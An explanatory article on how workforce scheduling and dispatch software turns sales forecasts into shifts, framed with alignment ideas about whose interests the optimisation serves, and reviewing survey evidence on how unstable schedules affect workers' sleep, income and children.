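# Aligning Workforce Scheduling Algorithms with the People Being Scheduled

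## What does a scheduling algorithm decide, and for whom?

Workforce scheduling means deciding which employees work at which hours. Managers once did this by hand, but many large shops, restaurants, hospitals and warehouses now use software that drafts the weekly schedule from a forecast of how busy the site will be. Delivery and ride-hailing companies use software to assign each job as it comes in. Employers buy or build these systems, so the systems are mostly built around what employers measure, chiefly labour cost and coverage (having enough people present). Their decisions also determine when an employee can sleep, take a class or collect a child from school.

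Denise, an invented example, works part time in a chain clothing store. On Thursday evening her phone shows the schedule for the week that starts on Sunday. She has noon to five on Sunday, two to ten on Thursday (closing the shop), seven to noon on Friday (opening it again) and ten to four on Saturday. On Tuesday she must keep four to eight free and call the store at two to find out whether she is needed. She isn't. On Saturday sales are slow, the software flags the store as overstaffed, and the manager sends her home at two. Denise has kept 28 hours free and worked 22 of them. The software picked most of the hours, and her manager changed two shifts in the draft and approved the rest.

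Tomasz, also invented, delivers restaurant food by bicycle. On Monday he used the app to book a Friday block from six to nine. At ten past six on Friday, his phone shows an offer with a restaurant, a distance, a fee and a half-minute countdown. He accepts, finishes at ten to seven, and gets no offers for the next half hour. He turns down the next one because it would take him across the river, gets another ten minutes later, and ends the evening with four deliveries. The software chooses which courier sees each order and sets the fee. Tomasz can't tell whether the empty half hour came from a lack of orders, a surplus of couriers or his own record of refusals. *Workers’ Health under Algorithmic Management* describes a similar pattern at apps such as DoorDash, Instacart, GrubHub and Relay, which allow or require workers to choose shifts in advance but still leave them to find the next job,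 and pay them only for the time spent on a task.

### The terms

Denise's list of shifts is a schedule (a rota or roster in some countries), which commits a person to certain hours some days ahead. Tomasz's app does dispatch, which assigns single jobs to workers in real time and commits them to each job for the next half hour or so.

Both belong to algorithmic management, the use of software to do wholly or partly what managers did: assign, monitor, evaluate or pay work. The term is broad. The definition in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief from the intergovernmental economic organisation, takes in tools that merely collect data about workers, and the tools need not involve AI at all. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about fifteen uses, the first of which is allocating work schedules. In the United States 90% of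 firms had at least one such tool, against an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. (These shares cover all fifteen uses, so they don't reveal how many firms schedule by software.)

A narrower definition is common in research on gig work. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian platforms, lists five features: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment, automatic implementation of decisions, dealing with a system instead of a person, and low transparency. Tomasz's evening fits that list well, but Denise's week fits it less well because a manager she can talk to still approves the schedule.

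Her store uses just-in-time scheduling, setting and changing shifts at short notice so that staffing closely follows expected demand. Tuesday was an on-call shift, for which a worker must stay available but may get neither work nor pay. On Thursday night and Friday morning she was scheduled for a clopening (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning), with nine hours between the shifts. She had three days' advance notice, counted from the schedule's publication to its first shift. Researchers usually compare notice with a two-week standard, which most US fair-workweek laws (state and local scheduling laws, now in ten jurisdictions) also require.

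### How common these practices are

The best US numbers come from the Shift Project, a research group led by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett. Its *About Us* page puts the US service sector at 25 million workers, nearly a fifth of the workforce. The group has surveyed more than 200,000 hourly workers at large firms since 2016. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett 2026) reports five measures for 2023 to 2025, and Shift Project (2022) reports the same five for fall 2021.

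| Practice | Shift Project, fall 2021 | Schneider and Harknett, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' advance notice | 64% | 59% |
| On-call shift in the past month | 21% | 26% |
| Clopening in the past month | 36% | 42% |
| Shift time changed in the past month | 57% | 63% |
| Shift cancelled in the past month | 11% | 15% |

Nearly nine in ten workers in the later period experienced at least one of the five practices. Advance notice seems to have improved a little, while the other four practices each became more common by four to six percentage points. These changes may not reflect a real trend, because the later figures pool food service, retail, logistics and hospitality, and a different mix of industries could produce shifts of this size.

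The survey's wording, printed in *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), also affects its figures. A clopening counts only if the worker had less than 11 hours off in between. A shift counts as changed if the employer altered its timing or length at all, so a request to stay a little later counts as much as a move from morning to night. The questions also record only whether something happened in the past month, not how often. The 63% is therefore the hardest number in the table to interpret. The researchers recruit through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at employees of particular companies, and about 1.1% of the people who see an advertisement contribute data. This is not a probability sample, though Schneider and colleagues report that its wages and schedules closely match those in standard national surveys.

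Short notice is much less common outside the service sector. The National Women's Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, cites the American Job Quality Study, in which 27% of all US employees had less than two weeks' notice, under half the service-sector share. Notice can also be much shorter than two weeks. In a Los Angeles survey by the Shift Project (2026), 27% of workers had less than a week's notice, and almost two thirds of those had two days or less.

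A commonly cited figure for platform workers in the European Union is about 43 million, which Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) repeated in December 2026 in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The figure began as a forecast in the Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU*, which put the number at 28.3 million in 2022 and expected 43 million in 2025. The European Labour Authority also presents it as an estimate. Representative surveys find far fewer platform workers. *Online platform work in the European Union*, from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, reports that such surveys consistently put platform work at 2–5% of EU employment, or at most about 10 million of the roughly 200 million people employed. So 43 million looks more like an upper bound than a count. It also includes translators and programmers who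 find clients online, although rides and deliveries account for 63% of platform workers' earnings in the Council of the EU's breakdown.

### Who wants what from a schedule

Head office wants sales at the lowest payroll that will support them. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), a study of Gap clothing stores, begins by quoting Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, who called payroll "one of the most important parts of overhead". It also cites operations management research which found that matching staff to incoming customers is a key driver of a store's profit. To head office, then, a schedule that tracks demand hour by hour looks like good management.

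The store manager wants enough people on the floor when they're needed, people who turn up, and a schedule that doesn't take half a day to write. The manager has to achieve this within a budget of hours that somebody else sets.

Workers' preferences are harder to summarize. Williams and colleagues distinguish four aspects of a schedule: consistency (similar shifts from week to week), predictability (knowing the shifts in advance), adequacy (enough hours) and input (a say in when the shifts fall). People weigh these differently. A student may care most about input and a single parent about consistency, while someone behind on rent may take any hours available. *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) notes from earlier research that some workers prefer a fixed schedule imposed by others because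 it makes their free time predictable. Input is scarce. In a representative 2016 US survey that Williams and colleagues cite, only 17% of hourly workers said they determined how many hours they worked.

Co-workers want the same good shifts, and they also care who is on with them, since a hard evening goes better with the right team. Customers want short queues, long opening hours and staff who know where things are. In a care home, the customers are the residents, and the purpose of the schedule is to have enough carers at every hour. The worker's family wants to know who will be home for dinner. Families are easy to forget. Uhde and colleagues, for example, list management, healthcare workers and the people in care as the parties to a schedule, and mention family and friends only as part of the worker's private life.

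Some of these wants conflict. If the store needs four people on Saturday and five can work, only one of them can have the day off. Staying open late suits shoppers but keeps some worker from putting a child to bed. Denise may want extra hours that her family would rather she refused. Dispatch also creates conflict between workers. One interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* described frequent complaints that newcomers to a platform got more orders and better pay than experienced workers.

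Other conflicts are less expected. The Gap store managers traced many late changes to head office, which sent inaccurate information about shipments, altered promotions at the last minute and scheduled visits by corporate leaders. Managers and shop staff would both like the schedule to hold, but head office disrupts it, even though it most wants payroll under control. In the German retirement community where Uhde and colleagues tested a new scheduling app, the workers hoped for more control over their shifts and the planners hoped to save time. Both hopes were reasonable, but an app that asks 45 carers what they want may not also produce a schedule quickly.

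### What alignment means here

A scheduling program takes these wants into account only if somebody writes them into its objective function or its constraints. The objective function is the quantity that the program minimizes or maximizes, such as the week's wage bill. A hard constraint is a rule that a schedule may never break, such as a legal minimum number of staff, and a soft constraint is one that it may break at a set penalty.

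Suppose the program compares two drafts of Denise's week. The first costs $6,000 in wages across the store and includes her clopening. The second gives the five-hour Friday opening to a colleague who earns 80 cents an hour more, and costs $6,004. The program picks the first, as it was designed to. It would do so even if Denise would give up $50 to avoid the early start, because the function doesn't include what avoiding it is worth to her.

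Alignment here concerns whether the quantity the program optimizes matches the interests of the people its decisions affect. The word comes from AI research, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines it using ideas from economics. A principal is a party whose interests a system is meant to serve, and the agent is whoever or whatever acts for that party, here the software. LaCroix separates three sources of trouble. The objective may be a poor stand-in for what the principal wants, the principal may be unable to see or check what the agent does, or the system may serve one group of principals at the expense of another. Scheduling can have all three problems. The wage bill is only a stand-in for profit, Tomasz cannot inspect the dispatch system, and the objective gives no weight to Denise's $50.

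*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a world with *L* attributes that a person cares about, limited resources to spread among them, and a machine whose reward covers only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. It proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed reward of this kind eventually leaves the person worse off without limit, because the machine keeps moving resources away from the attributes its reward leaves out. If a scheduling program's objective contains only wages and coverage, it leaves out rest and advance notice, and the program will give up any amount of either to save a dollar. In practice the harm has limits, since Denise can quit and a hard constraint can guarantee a minimum rest between shifts, but the pressure on rest and notice is still downward.

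### Why several principals are harder than one

With a single principal, a wrong objective is a mistake about what that person wants, and in principle the person can point it out. Suppose the designers now add a penalty for clopenings. Denise would set it at $50, head office might accept $4, and the colleague who would have to work the Friday opening instead would prefer no penalty. Even if the designers knew all three preferences exactly, they still wouldn't know which number to enter.

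LaCroix concludes that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal while misaligned relative to another, so calling it "aligned" without saying for whom is incomplete. The overlap between people's preferences also shrinks as their number grows, and what everybody still shares, such as fairness, is too vague to put in a program. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more varied people. Scheduling software does one narrow job, which should make alignment easier, but it does that job for very large numbers of people who want different things.

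Asking people what they want is harder when there are several of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that acts for several people and has to learn what each of them values. Results from voting theory apply to such a machine, and they suggest that people may gain by misrepresenting their wishes. Denise might mark Saturdays as impossible when she merely dislikes them. If her colleagues do the same, the store appears to have no Saturday staff, and its manager can't tell whom Saturday work would really hurt. In the version the paper analyses most closely, people show their preferences by making choices whose results they have to live with, so pretending has a downside for them. Ticking "unavailable" in an app has very little downside for Denise, unless the software also gives fewer hours to people who tick it often.

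## How does software turn a sales forecast into shifts?

The hours in Denise's schedule come from a forecast that starts with last year's sales. Williams and colleagues describe the usual sequence in retail. To staff week 20 of this year, the finance department looks up the store's sales or footfall (the number of people who came in) for week 20 of last year. A proprietary formula adjusts that number for business trends and the weather, and another converts the result into hours of labour. Software then divides the hours into shifts and assigns each one to a named worker. The manager edits and publishes the draft, and changes continue until the shift is over.

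### From last year's customers to this year's hours

An invented shop is open from 10 to 19. On the same Saturday last year it had 15 customers an hour from 10 to 12, 50 from 12 to 14, 18 from 14 to 17 and 48 from 17 to 19. Business has grown by 10%, so the forecast is 16.5, 55, 19.8 and 52.8 customers an hour. The company wants one employee for every 20 customers an hour, rounded up, so the shop needs 1 person from 10 to 12, 3 from 12 to 14, 1 from 14 to 17 and 3 from 17 to 19.

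Because staffing is rounded to whole people, a small change in the forecast can change how many people are scheduled. If growth were 12% instead of 10%, the afternoon figure would rise from 19.8 to 20.2, and the rule would require a second person for three hours. Customers wouldn't notice a difference that small, but it determines whether one employee works that afternoon.

Commercial products follow the same steps. The *Concept* pages in the manual for Workday, a large business software suite, explain how users scale a forecast up or down for seasons and events, set sales forecasts and labour budgets by the day or week, and then click a button to generate labour demand. Workday's product sheet also lists volume-based rules, like the 20-customer rule above, and fixed activities for tasks that must be done however many customers come.

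The hours budget matters as much as the hourly pattern. At Gap, head office set each store's weekly hours from the sales forecast and some fixed workload estimates, and the scheduling system filled exactly that many. A store manager told Williams and colleagues that if a store went over, an email went to the whole district with that store highlighted in red. In earlier research at another retailer, 83% of store managers rated staying within the hours budget "very important", compared with 60% for having the right mix of skills in the store.

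Last year's sales also depend on last year's staffing. O'Reilly's *AI for Labor Budgets and Scheduling* describes a "store death spiral", in which a bad month shrinks the labour budget, fewer people restock the shelves, and sales fall again. Footfall is a somewhat safer basis for a forecast because it includes customers who leave without buying, though they may not come back next year. Equitable Growth's *A research roundup on unpredictable schedules in the United States* cites a study of large retail stores that found systematic understaffing at peak hours. The spiral would produce that pattern, but so would a head office that sets budgets too low.

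### From hours to shifts

The invented shop needs 2 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 17 hours of work. The cheapest plan pays for exactly 17 hours, in five shifts: 10:00–14:00, 12:00–14:00, 12:00–19:00, and two of 17:00–19:00. Three shifts last only two hours, and no 17-hour plan can have fewer. Two people have to arrive at 17:00 and leave at 19:00. Two people also have to leave at 14:00, and at least one of them has worked just two hours, because only one person was there before noon.

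If the shop cannot schedule anyone for less than four hours, the cheapest plan takes 22 paid hours in four shifts: 10–14, 12–19, 12–19 and 15–19.

| Time | People needed | Present, 17-hour plan | Present, 22-hour plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12–14 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 15–17 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 17–19 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At $18 an hour the first plan costs $306 and the second $396, a difference of $90 a day.

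A program can find both plans by listing every permitted shift and choosing how many people work each one, so that every hour is covered at the lowest cost. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) traces this approach, called set covering, to a 1954 paper by the mathematician George Dantzig. If shifts start and finish on the hour, the shop has 45 possible shifts, and the four-hour minimum leaves 21 of them. Removing options can never make the cheapest plan cheaper, so when a program counts only wages, any rule that protects workers will either raise the plan's cost or leave it unchanged.

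### What the extra $90 buys

All five extra hours fall between 14:00 and 17:00, when one person is enough according to the forecast. A wage-minimizing program treats these hours as waste, but whether they are wasted depends on effects that its objective function leaves out.

Some of those effects fall on the workers. A two-hour shift pays $36, but a worker who travels half an hour each way spends three hours on it and earns $12 an hour before bus fare. The four-hour shift pays $72 for five hours, or $14.40 an hour.

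Other costs fall on the employer. In *Demand fluctuations, precarious incomes, and employee turnover*, Kesavan and Kuhnen used a retailer's personnel records to isolate changes in pay caused by changes in customer traffic, which workers don't control. They found that lower pay and larger week-to-week swings in pay made more employees leave without improving revenue. Williams and colleagues report Kesavan and Kuhnen's estimate that turnover may have cost the retailer as much as 20% of its payroll.

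Ending turnover would save the shop 20% of payroll, or $61 a day, which wouldn't repay the $90. The rest would have to come from extra sales, which are possible because people with a quiet afternoon can restock shelves, clear the fitting rooms and help customers. Suppose the shop sells $125 of goods per paid hour, the average in the Gap stores, and keeps 40% of that after paying for the goods (an invented margin). Without any savings from turnover, it would need $225 more in sales a day, a rise of about 11%. If the longer shifts also halved the cost of turnover, a 7% rise would be enough. Williams and colleagues found the same rise in median sales when Gap stores adopted steadier schedules, though those stores changed much more than the length of shifts. The four-hour minimum might or might not pay for itself, and a program that only minimizes wages doesn't calculate the effects on sales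 and turnover that would decide it.

### From shifts to names

The next step assigns the shifts to people. Its standard form is an integer program, a problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each unknown is the answer to a yes/no question: does this worker work this shift? For a single day, the program has to

minimize Σ *c*(*i*,*s*) · *x*(*i*,*s*) + *w* · Σ *p*(*i*,*s*) · *x*(*i*,*s*)

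while obeying these hard constraints:

- Σ *a*(*s*,*t*) · *x*(*i*,*s*) ≥ *d*(*t*) for every hour *t* (enough people are present)
- Σ *x*(*i*,*s*) ≤ 1 for every worker *i*, adding over shifts (nobody works two shifts in a day)
- *x*(*i*,*s*) = 0 whenever worker *i* is unavailable for shift *s*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i*, *s*, *t* | a worker, a possible shift, an hour of the day |
| *x*(*i*,*s*) | 1 if worker *i* works shift *s*, otherwise 0 |
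| *c*(*i*,*s*) | the wage cost of that assignment, such as $72 for four hours at $18 |
| *a*(*s*,*t*) | 1 if shift *s* includes hour *t*, otherwise 0 |
| *d*(*t*) | the number of people needed in hour *t*, such as 3 at noon |
| *p*(*i*,*s*) | 1 if worker *i* would rather not work shift *s*, otherwise 0 |
| *w* | the weight, in dollars, on each preference that the schedule overrides |
| Σ | add up over all workers and shifts, unless the line says otherwise |

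The weight *w* is the most the program will add to wages to spare one person one unwanted shift. At *w* = $10, it will spend up to $10 more. At *w* = 0, it satisfies preferences only by chance. The two drafts of Denise's week differed by $4, so with any penalty above $4 for a clopening, the program would have chosen the other draft. Real programs have many such terms, and somebody has to choose the weight for each.

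Designers also decide which constraints are hard. If coverage is a hard constraint and half the staff are ill, the program returns no schedule. *A Mixed-integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket* (Gusmeroli and Bettinelli, 2024) describes a model built for a large Italian retailer that avoids this problem by minimizing uncovered demand while keeping legal and company rules hard. The model would leave a till unstaffed rather than break a rest rule.

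Twenty workers and thirty possible shifts give 600 yes/no variables, and the number of ways to set them has 181 digits. Gusmeroli and Bettinelli note that building such schedules is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Solvers still work in practice because they can rule out huge groups of combinations at once. The Italian model matched the retailer's existing level of coverage in a few minutes, while managers needed hours. *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes*, a 2021 study of Toronto's city-run homes, reports that scheduling that could take tens of hours over two weeks now takes 15 minutes for most schedules. Most nurses also got their most preferred shifts. The researchers expected fewer absences as a result but couldn't check, because the city hadn't collected absence data systematically.

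### How availability decides who gets hours

The third constraint in the program depends on availability, the hours that workers say they can work. If Denise marks Wednesdays as unavailable, the program sets all her Wednesday variables to zero. Gap's store managers told Williams and colleagues that they scrupulously respected availability. Workers can therefore generally rule out hours, but they often can't control which of their available hours they are scheduled to work.

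Using the veto also reduces a worker's chances of getting hours. In the shop with the four-hour minimum, a student who is free only after 15:00 fits one of the day's four shifts, while somebody with open availability (free at any time) fits all four. The second person has an advantage even if the program has no rule that rewards open availability, and is also easier to schedule when a colleague calls in sick.

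Even open availability doesn't guarantee a full week. Williams and colleagues describe a sequence in which full-time workers get their hours first and part-timers share the rest. Part-timers are usually available for more hours than remain, so the algorithm spreads those hours over many of them. If 120 hours remain, a store with twelve part-timers may give each of them 10 hours instead of giving six of them 20. At Gap, only 5% of the hourly sales and stock staff worked full time.

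About half of Gap's part-timers wanted more hours, and 49% had a second job. A second job limits when a worker is available for the first, which reduces the hours they can get there and makes the second job harder to give up. This also causes problems for the employer. When managers asked people to stay late, some had to leave for their other job, and some managers who wanted to offer more weekly hours found that their staff could no longer work them.

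### When managers change the draft

Managers rewrite much of what the software produces. Williams and colleagues cite research published in 2017 on another retailer, where store managers edited 70% of schedules. *AI Powered Analytics*, by the scheduling vendor Indeavor, gives a newer figure from a Harvard Business write-up of a study of 99 million shifts, in which managers overrode the generated schedule for 84% of shifts. The two figures don't show a trend, because one counts schedules and the other counts shifts. A schedule counts as edited if even one shift changes, so 84% of shifts means far more rewriting than 70% of schedules. Indeavor, which sells a remedy for bad input data, blames such data for the overrides.

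Gap's managers complained that their system didn't account for skill, so it might put three new hires on the floor together. It also built every week from scratch and had no way to copy last week's schedule. "I wish PM would remember who I'm plugging in where," said one manager, using the system's initials. At the start of the study, some people at head office put the complaints down to "emotional scheduling", a phrase that vendors had promoted, and discouraged managers from making changes.

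Research gives some support to managers who override the software. A chapter of *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024), written with two co-authors, examines how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Another chapter argues that inconsistent schedules may fit demand better but can make workers late or absent more often. A manager who gives a worker the same shifts every week may therefore improve the store's results even if the schedule scores worse on the software's own measure. In the Gap experiment, the managers who introduced steadier schedules usually did so by overriding part or all of the software's draft.

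But some edits serve the manager more than the business or the staff. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* relays a Business Insider report that warehouse managers repeatedly overrode a new AI labour-management system, particularly when its recommendations seemed to threaten their own area's productivity. *Algorithmic Scheduling in Industry* (Unruh, Haid and colleagues, 2022) also warns that a manager who assigns shifts by hand may favour certain employees. So a high override rate is weak evidence about the software's quality. It would help to know which shifts managers changed and what happened afterwards.

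Managers also struggle to predict the effects of an edit, since moving one person can leave a gap somewhere else. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) tested a tool that explains these effects with employees of a company called Terranova. They had to repair schedules and state the correct cost, either by hand or with the tool, and they produced better schedules in less time with the tool. Explaining the effects of edits seems more promising than telling managers to leave the draft alone, because managers often have information that the program lacks.

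### Publication and late changes

Once the manager approves the draft, workers can see it and plan around it, but the schedule can still change. Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws* draws on 2016 records from 25 restaurants of one chain, which told servers their shifts a week ahead. Managers then adjusted those shifts at short notice or in real time when staffing didn't match customer demand.

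Better forecasts of customer numbers would prevent only some of these changes. In the Gap stores, Williams and colleagues found that changes in footfall explained just 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours, the same share as in an earlier study of a different retailer. Staff illness and bad inputs from head office account for some of the rest. One manager expected a shipment of 250 boxes and got 11, so a program using the expected figure would have scheduled too many people to unload it.

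When the manager sends Denise home at two on a slow Saturday, she loses two hours' wages, which the store saves. Unruh and colleagues describe such late changes as firms shifting business risk onto employees, who then bear the consequences of too much or too little staffing.

One late change can also lead to others. If the manager reruns the program, it searches for the cheapest schedule under the new conditions and may move six people to save $5, because the original objective includes no penalty for changing published shifts. Another soft constraint can add a penalty for every assignment that differs from the published schedule. Timefold's *Configuring employee well-being*, a 2026 guide to a commercial scheduling engine, recommends such constraints for revising an existing schedule, along with a measure of how much each revision disrupts it. A larger penalty makes the program less likely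 to change published shifts.

### What scheduling products offer in 2026

The best independent overview comes from *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products. The websites advertised demand forecasts, break planning, shift recommendations and alerts about rule violations for managers. For workers, they advertised shift swapping, messaging and personal notes, most of which are useful only after somebody else has drawn up the schedule. Thirty-two products advertised help with labour law, and 23 mentioned particular fair-workweek provisions. The websites didn't disclose how these features work, so the counts measure what vendors promise.

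Several products let employers optimize for a wider range of factors. Workday says its software can assign workers by availability, preferences and skills, schedule shifts in steps as short as 15 minutes, and suggest replacement workers. The Timefold guide covers rest between shifts, repeating rotations, limits on demanding runs of shifts, travel time, preferred colleagues and an even spread of hours. It also advises planners not to always call on the same people as replacements. These features are technically ordinary and address many of the complaints from Gap's stores.

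Most of Timefold's well-being rules are soft, though, so the program may break them to keep the schedule workable or to satisfy a higher-priority rule. The customer sets the weights, so an employer could turn on every well-being feature, give each a tiny weight, and get almost the same schedules as before. The guide recommends measuring violations for each employee and adjusting the weights in response, which would reveal the problem to anyone who checked the measurements.

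A single set of weights may also suit some stores and not others. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 US retail chains and found that predictability, fairness, physical fatigue and managers' flexibility affect retention differently across locations, groups of employees and regional labour markets. They favour tailoring schedules locally with data that companies already hold. The weights would still be tuned to retention, so they would barely reflect how schedules affect workers who can't afford to quit.

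Unruh and colleagues designed a prototype for logistics that leaves more of the choice to people. Each worker can state up to four preferences about workstations, such as working alone or in a team. The program proposes several schedules. For each one, it shows how many shifts each person would work and how well the schedule meets that person's preferences, so the manager can see who would lose out before picking one. Workers later give feedback through an app or a tablet by the factory exit.

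Language models let managers question these systems in ordinary language. Indeavor suggests asking which shifts next week are most likely to be short-staffed and why, but warns that the answers can be confidently wrong if the records of skills and absences are out of date. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* concerns a more ambitious use, in which the language model helps write the integer program and a solver then works out the schedule. This could let a store manager add a rule in plain English without waiting for a specialist, but it could also introduce errors that are hard to notice. If a manager asks for "no early shift after a late one" and the model sets the minimum rest at eight hours instead of eleven, the solver will still return a complete schedule, and Denise's nine hours between Thursday night and Friday morning will be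 allowed.

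## What do unstable schedules do to workers' health, income and families?

Denise has nine hours between closing the store on Thursday and opening it on Friday. If travelling home and back, eating and showering take three of those hours, she gets at most six hours in bed. Giving that loss a weight in a scheduling program requires knowing how much harm such a schedule does. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of thousands of shop and restaurant workers, in which those with unstable schedules consistently report worse sleep, more distress and more trouble paying for things. It is harder to establish how much of this the schedules cause.

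### Distress and happiness

*Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett 2018, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2019) analysed Shift Project surveys of 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large US retail and food companies. The survey asked how often in the past month people had felt sad, nervous, restless, hopeless or overwhelmed by difficulties, or that everything was an effort. Respondents counted as distressed if they felt this way, on average, more than "a little of the time", and 54% met this fairly low threshold.

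Workers who had lost a shift with less than 24 hours' notice in the past month did worse on all three main outcomes. The figures below come from the Shift Project's brief on the published study and are adjusted for age, education, family, pay, usual hours and time in the job.

| Outcome | Shift cancelled in the past month | No shift cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 64% | under 50% |
| Fair or poor sleep | 82% | 72% |
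| "Not too happy" | 43% | 26% |

Workers who faced five or more kinds of schedule instability were about 30 percentage points more likely to report distress than those who faced one or two.

Schneider and Harknett then compared how changes to schedules and wages would affect distress. Their model predicts that ending on-call shifts would cut distress by 15 points among the workers who have them, and that guaranteeing 72 hours' notice would cut it by 4.5 points among those who now get less. Raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $11.25 would cut it by only 2 points among those who got the raise. The raise would reach more workers, but across the whole sample it would cut distress by no more than 1 point, compared with 3.8 points for ending on-call shifts and 5.6 for ending clopenings.

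These predictions rest on the strong assumption that a worker whose schedule improved would come to feel like workers who already have good schedules. Workers who feel miserable may also remember more disruptions at work but will probably still report the right hourly wage, which would inflate the link with schedules more than the link with pay. It seems safe to conclude that schedules matter a lot even among workers on the same wage, but it is much less certain that they matter several times as much as a large raise.

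### Sleep

Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020), in *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, used answers from over 16,000 workers at 144 companies to compare five features of a schedule (on-call shifts, changed shifts, clopenings, short notice and lack of control over start and finish times) with four measures of sleep. All five were associated with worse sleep on all four measures.

Workers with a recent clopening rated their sleep 0.19 points lower than otherwise similar workers did, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (very good). That is about the difference that would result if one worker in five dropped from "good" to "fair" and nobody else changed. The gap was the same for changed shifts and 0.12 points for on-call shifts.

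For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis for two well-known causes of bad sleep. Having a child under five was associated with a drop of 0.19 points, the same as a clopening, and working a regular night shift with a drop of 0.10. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, schedules were linked to sleep at least as strongly as having a small child was, although the link was significantly stronger in only seven.

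The night-shift comparison is less striking than it looks because Harknett and colleagues compared night workers with all other workers, and 60% of the sample had variable or rotating schedules, which are also associated with poor sleep. When Schneider and Harknett compared each type of schedule with regular day work in the earlier survey, night work was the most strongly associated with poor sleep.

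Both studies also help show how much notice is enough. Compared with workers who got less than a week, those with one to two weeks rated their sleep 0.07 points higher, and those with four weeks or more rated it 0.14 points higher, so about half of the difference appears once notice passes one week. Schneider and Harknett found no difference in distress between workers with one to two weeks' notice and those with more than two. If these links are causal, a scheduling program should penalize a change three days before a shift much more heavily than a change ten days before it.

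### Why variable hours differ from low hours

In the 2016–2017 survey, a worker's shortest week in the past month was on average 32% shorter than their longest. Somebody who averaged 25 hours might have worked 30 in one week and 20 in another.

Two hypothetical workers each earn $18 an hour and have weekly bills of $420. One works 25 hours every week, earns $450, and has $30 left. The other alternates between 20 and 30 hours, so she earns $360 one week and $540 the next. Both earn $1,800 over four weeks, but the second worker is $60 short in the first week. Unless she has savings, she has to borrow or pay a bill late. A $15 loan fee would take an eighth of the $120 she would otherwise have left after four weeks.

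A third worker who gets 20 hours every week earns less than the other two, but she knows how much she is short and when she is free, so she can look for a second job on fixed days. This is harder for the worker with variable hours because her free days keep changing. Low hours and variable hours therefore need different remedies, and an employer could fix the problem of variable hours without paying for extra ones.

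Many service workers have little to absorb a bad week. In Schneider and Harknett's sample, 40% said their household income went up and down from week to week, about half said they probably or certainly couldn't find $400 for an emergency, and a fifth had used a payday lender or a pawnshop in the past year. The study also cites a 2013 Federal Reserve survey in which people with volatile incomes named irregular work schedules as the most common reason. (Gig workers' earnings vary too, partly because of how platforms hand out jobs.)

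In *Hard Times* (2019), the same researchers, Schneider and Harknett, used a larger sample to study material hardship, which means going without basic things. The published version covered 37,263 workers at 127 companies, according to *Research Finds Unpredictable Work Schedules Increase Material Hardship*, a summary by the US housing organisation NLIHC. Workers with unpredictable schedules were more likely to go hungry and to have trouble with housing, medical care and utilities. The Institute for Research on Poverty adds that hardship rose steadily with the number of scheduling problems and that hunger was less common among workers with more notice of their schedules.

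Hardship could explain part of this link, since someone behind on the rent may agree to on-call shifts and late changes that a better-off colleague would refuse. But unstable schedules should still cause some of the hardship, because, as the invented example shows, it is enough for wages to arrive after the bills are due.

### Children

A parent with an on-call shift like Denise's on Tuesday has to arrange childcare from four to eight before knowing whether she will work. At $12 an hour, a babysitter would cost $48 for a shift that pays nothing if the store doesn't need her. If she waits until the two o'clock phone call, she has two hours to find someone. The Shift Project (2026) newsletter notes that parents with unstable schedules struggle to arrange good care.

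*Maternal exposure to work schedule unpredictability and child behavior* (Schneider and Harknett, 2021), based on a survey of 2,613 mothers, linked unpredictable schedules to externalizing behaviour (outward problems such as aggression) in their children. *Parental Exposure to Work Schedule Instability and Child Sleep Quality* reports that each of five scheduling practices was associated with poorer sleep among workers' children. *Work Schedule Quality and the Production of Parental Stress and Parenting Time* (Neerchal and Schneider, 2026), which used data from parents at 140 companies, found that poor schedules were generally associated with more stress and less time with children, although this varied by aspect of the schedule.

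Young children with asthma rely on their parents to notice wheezing, give them an inhaler and make appointments, which is harder when work hours keep changing. *Parents’ precarious work schedules and children’s asthma management* (Quinn, Perez and Schneider, 2026) studied 2,994 service workers with a child under ten. Parents whose shifts had changed at the last minute were 6 percentage points more likely to say that their child had wheezed in the past year, and parents who had worked a clopening were 5 points more likely. No scheduling practice in the study was clearly linked to how often the child wheezed.

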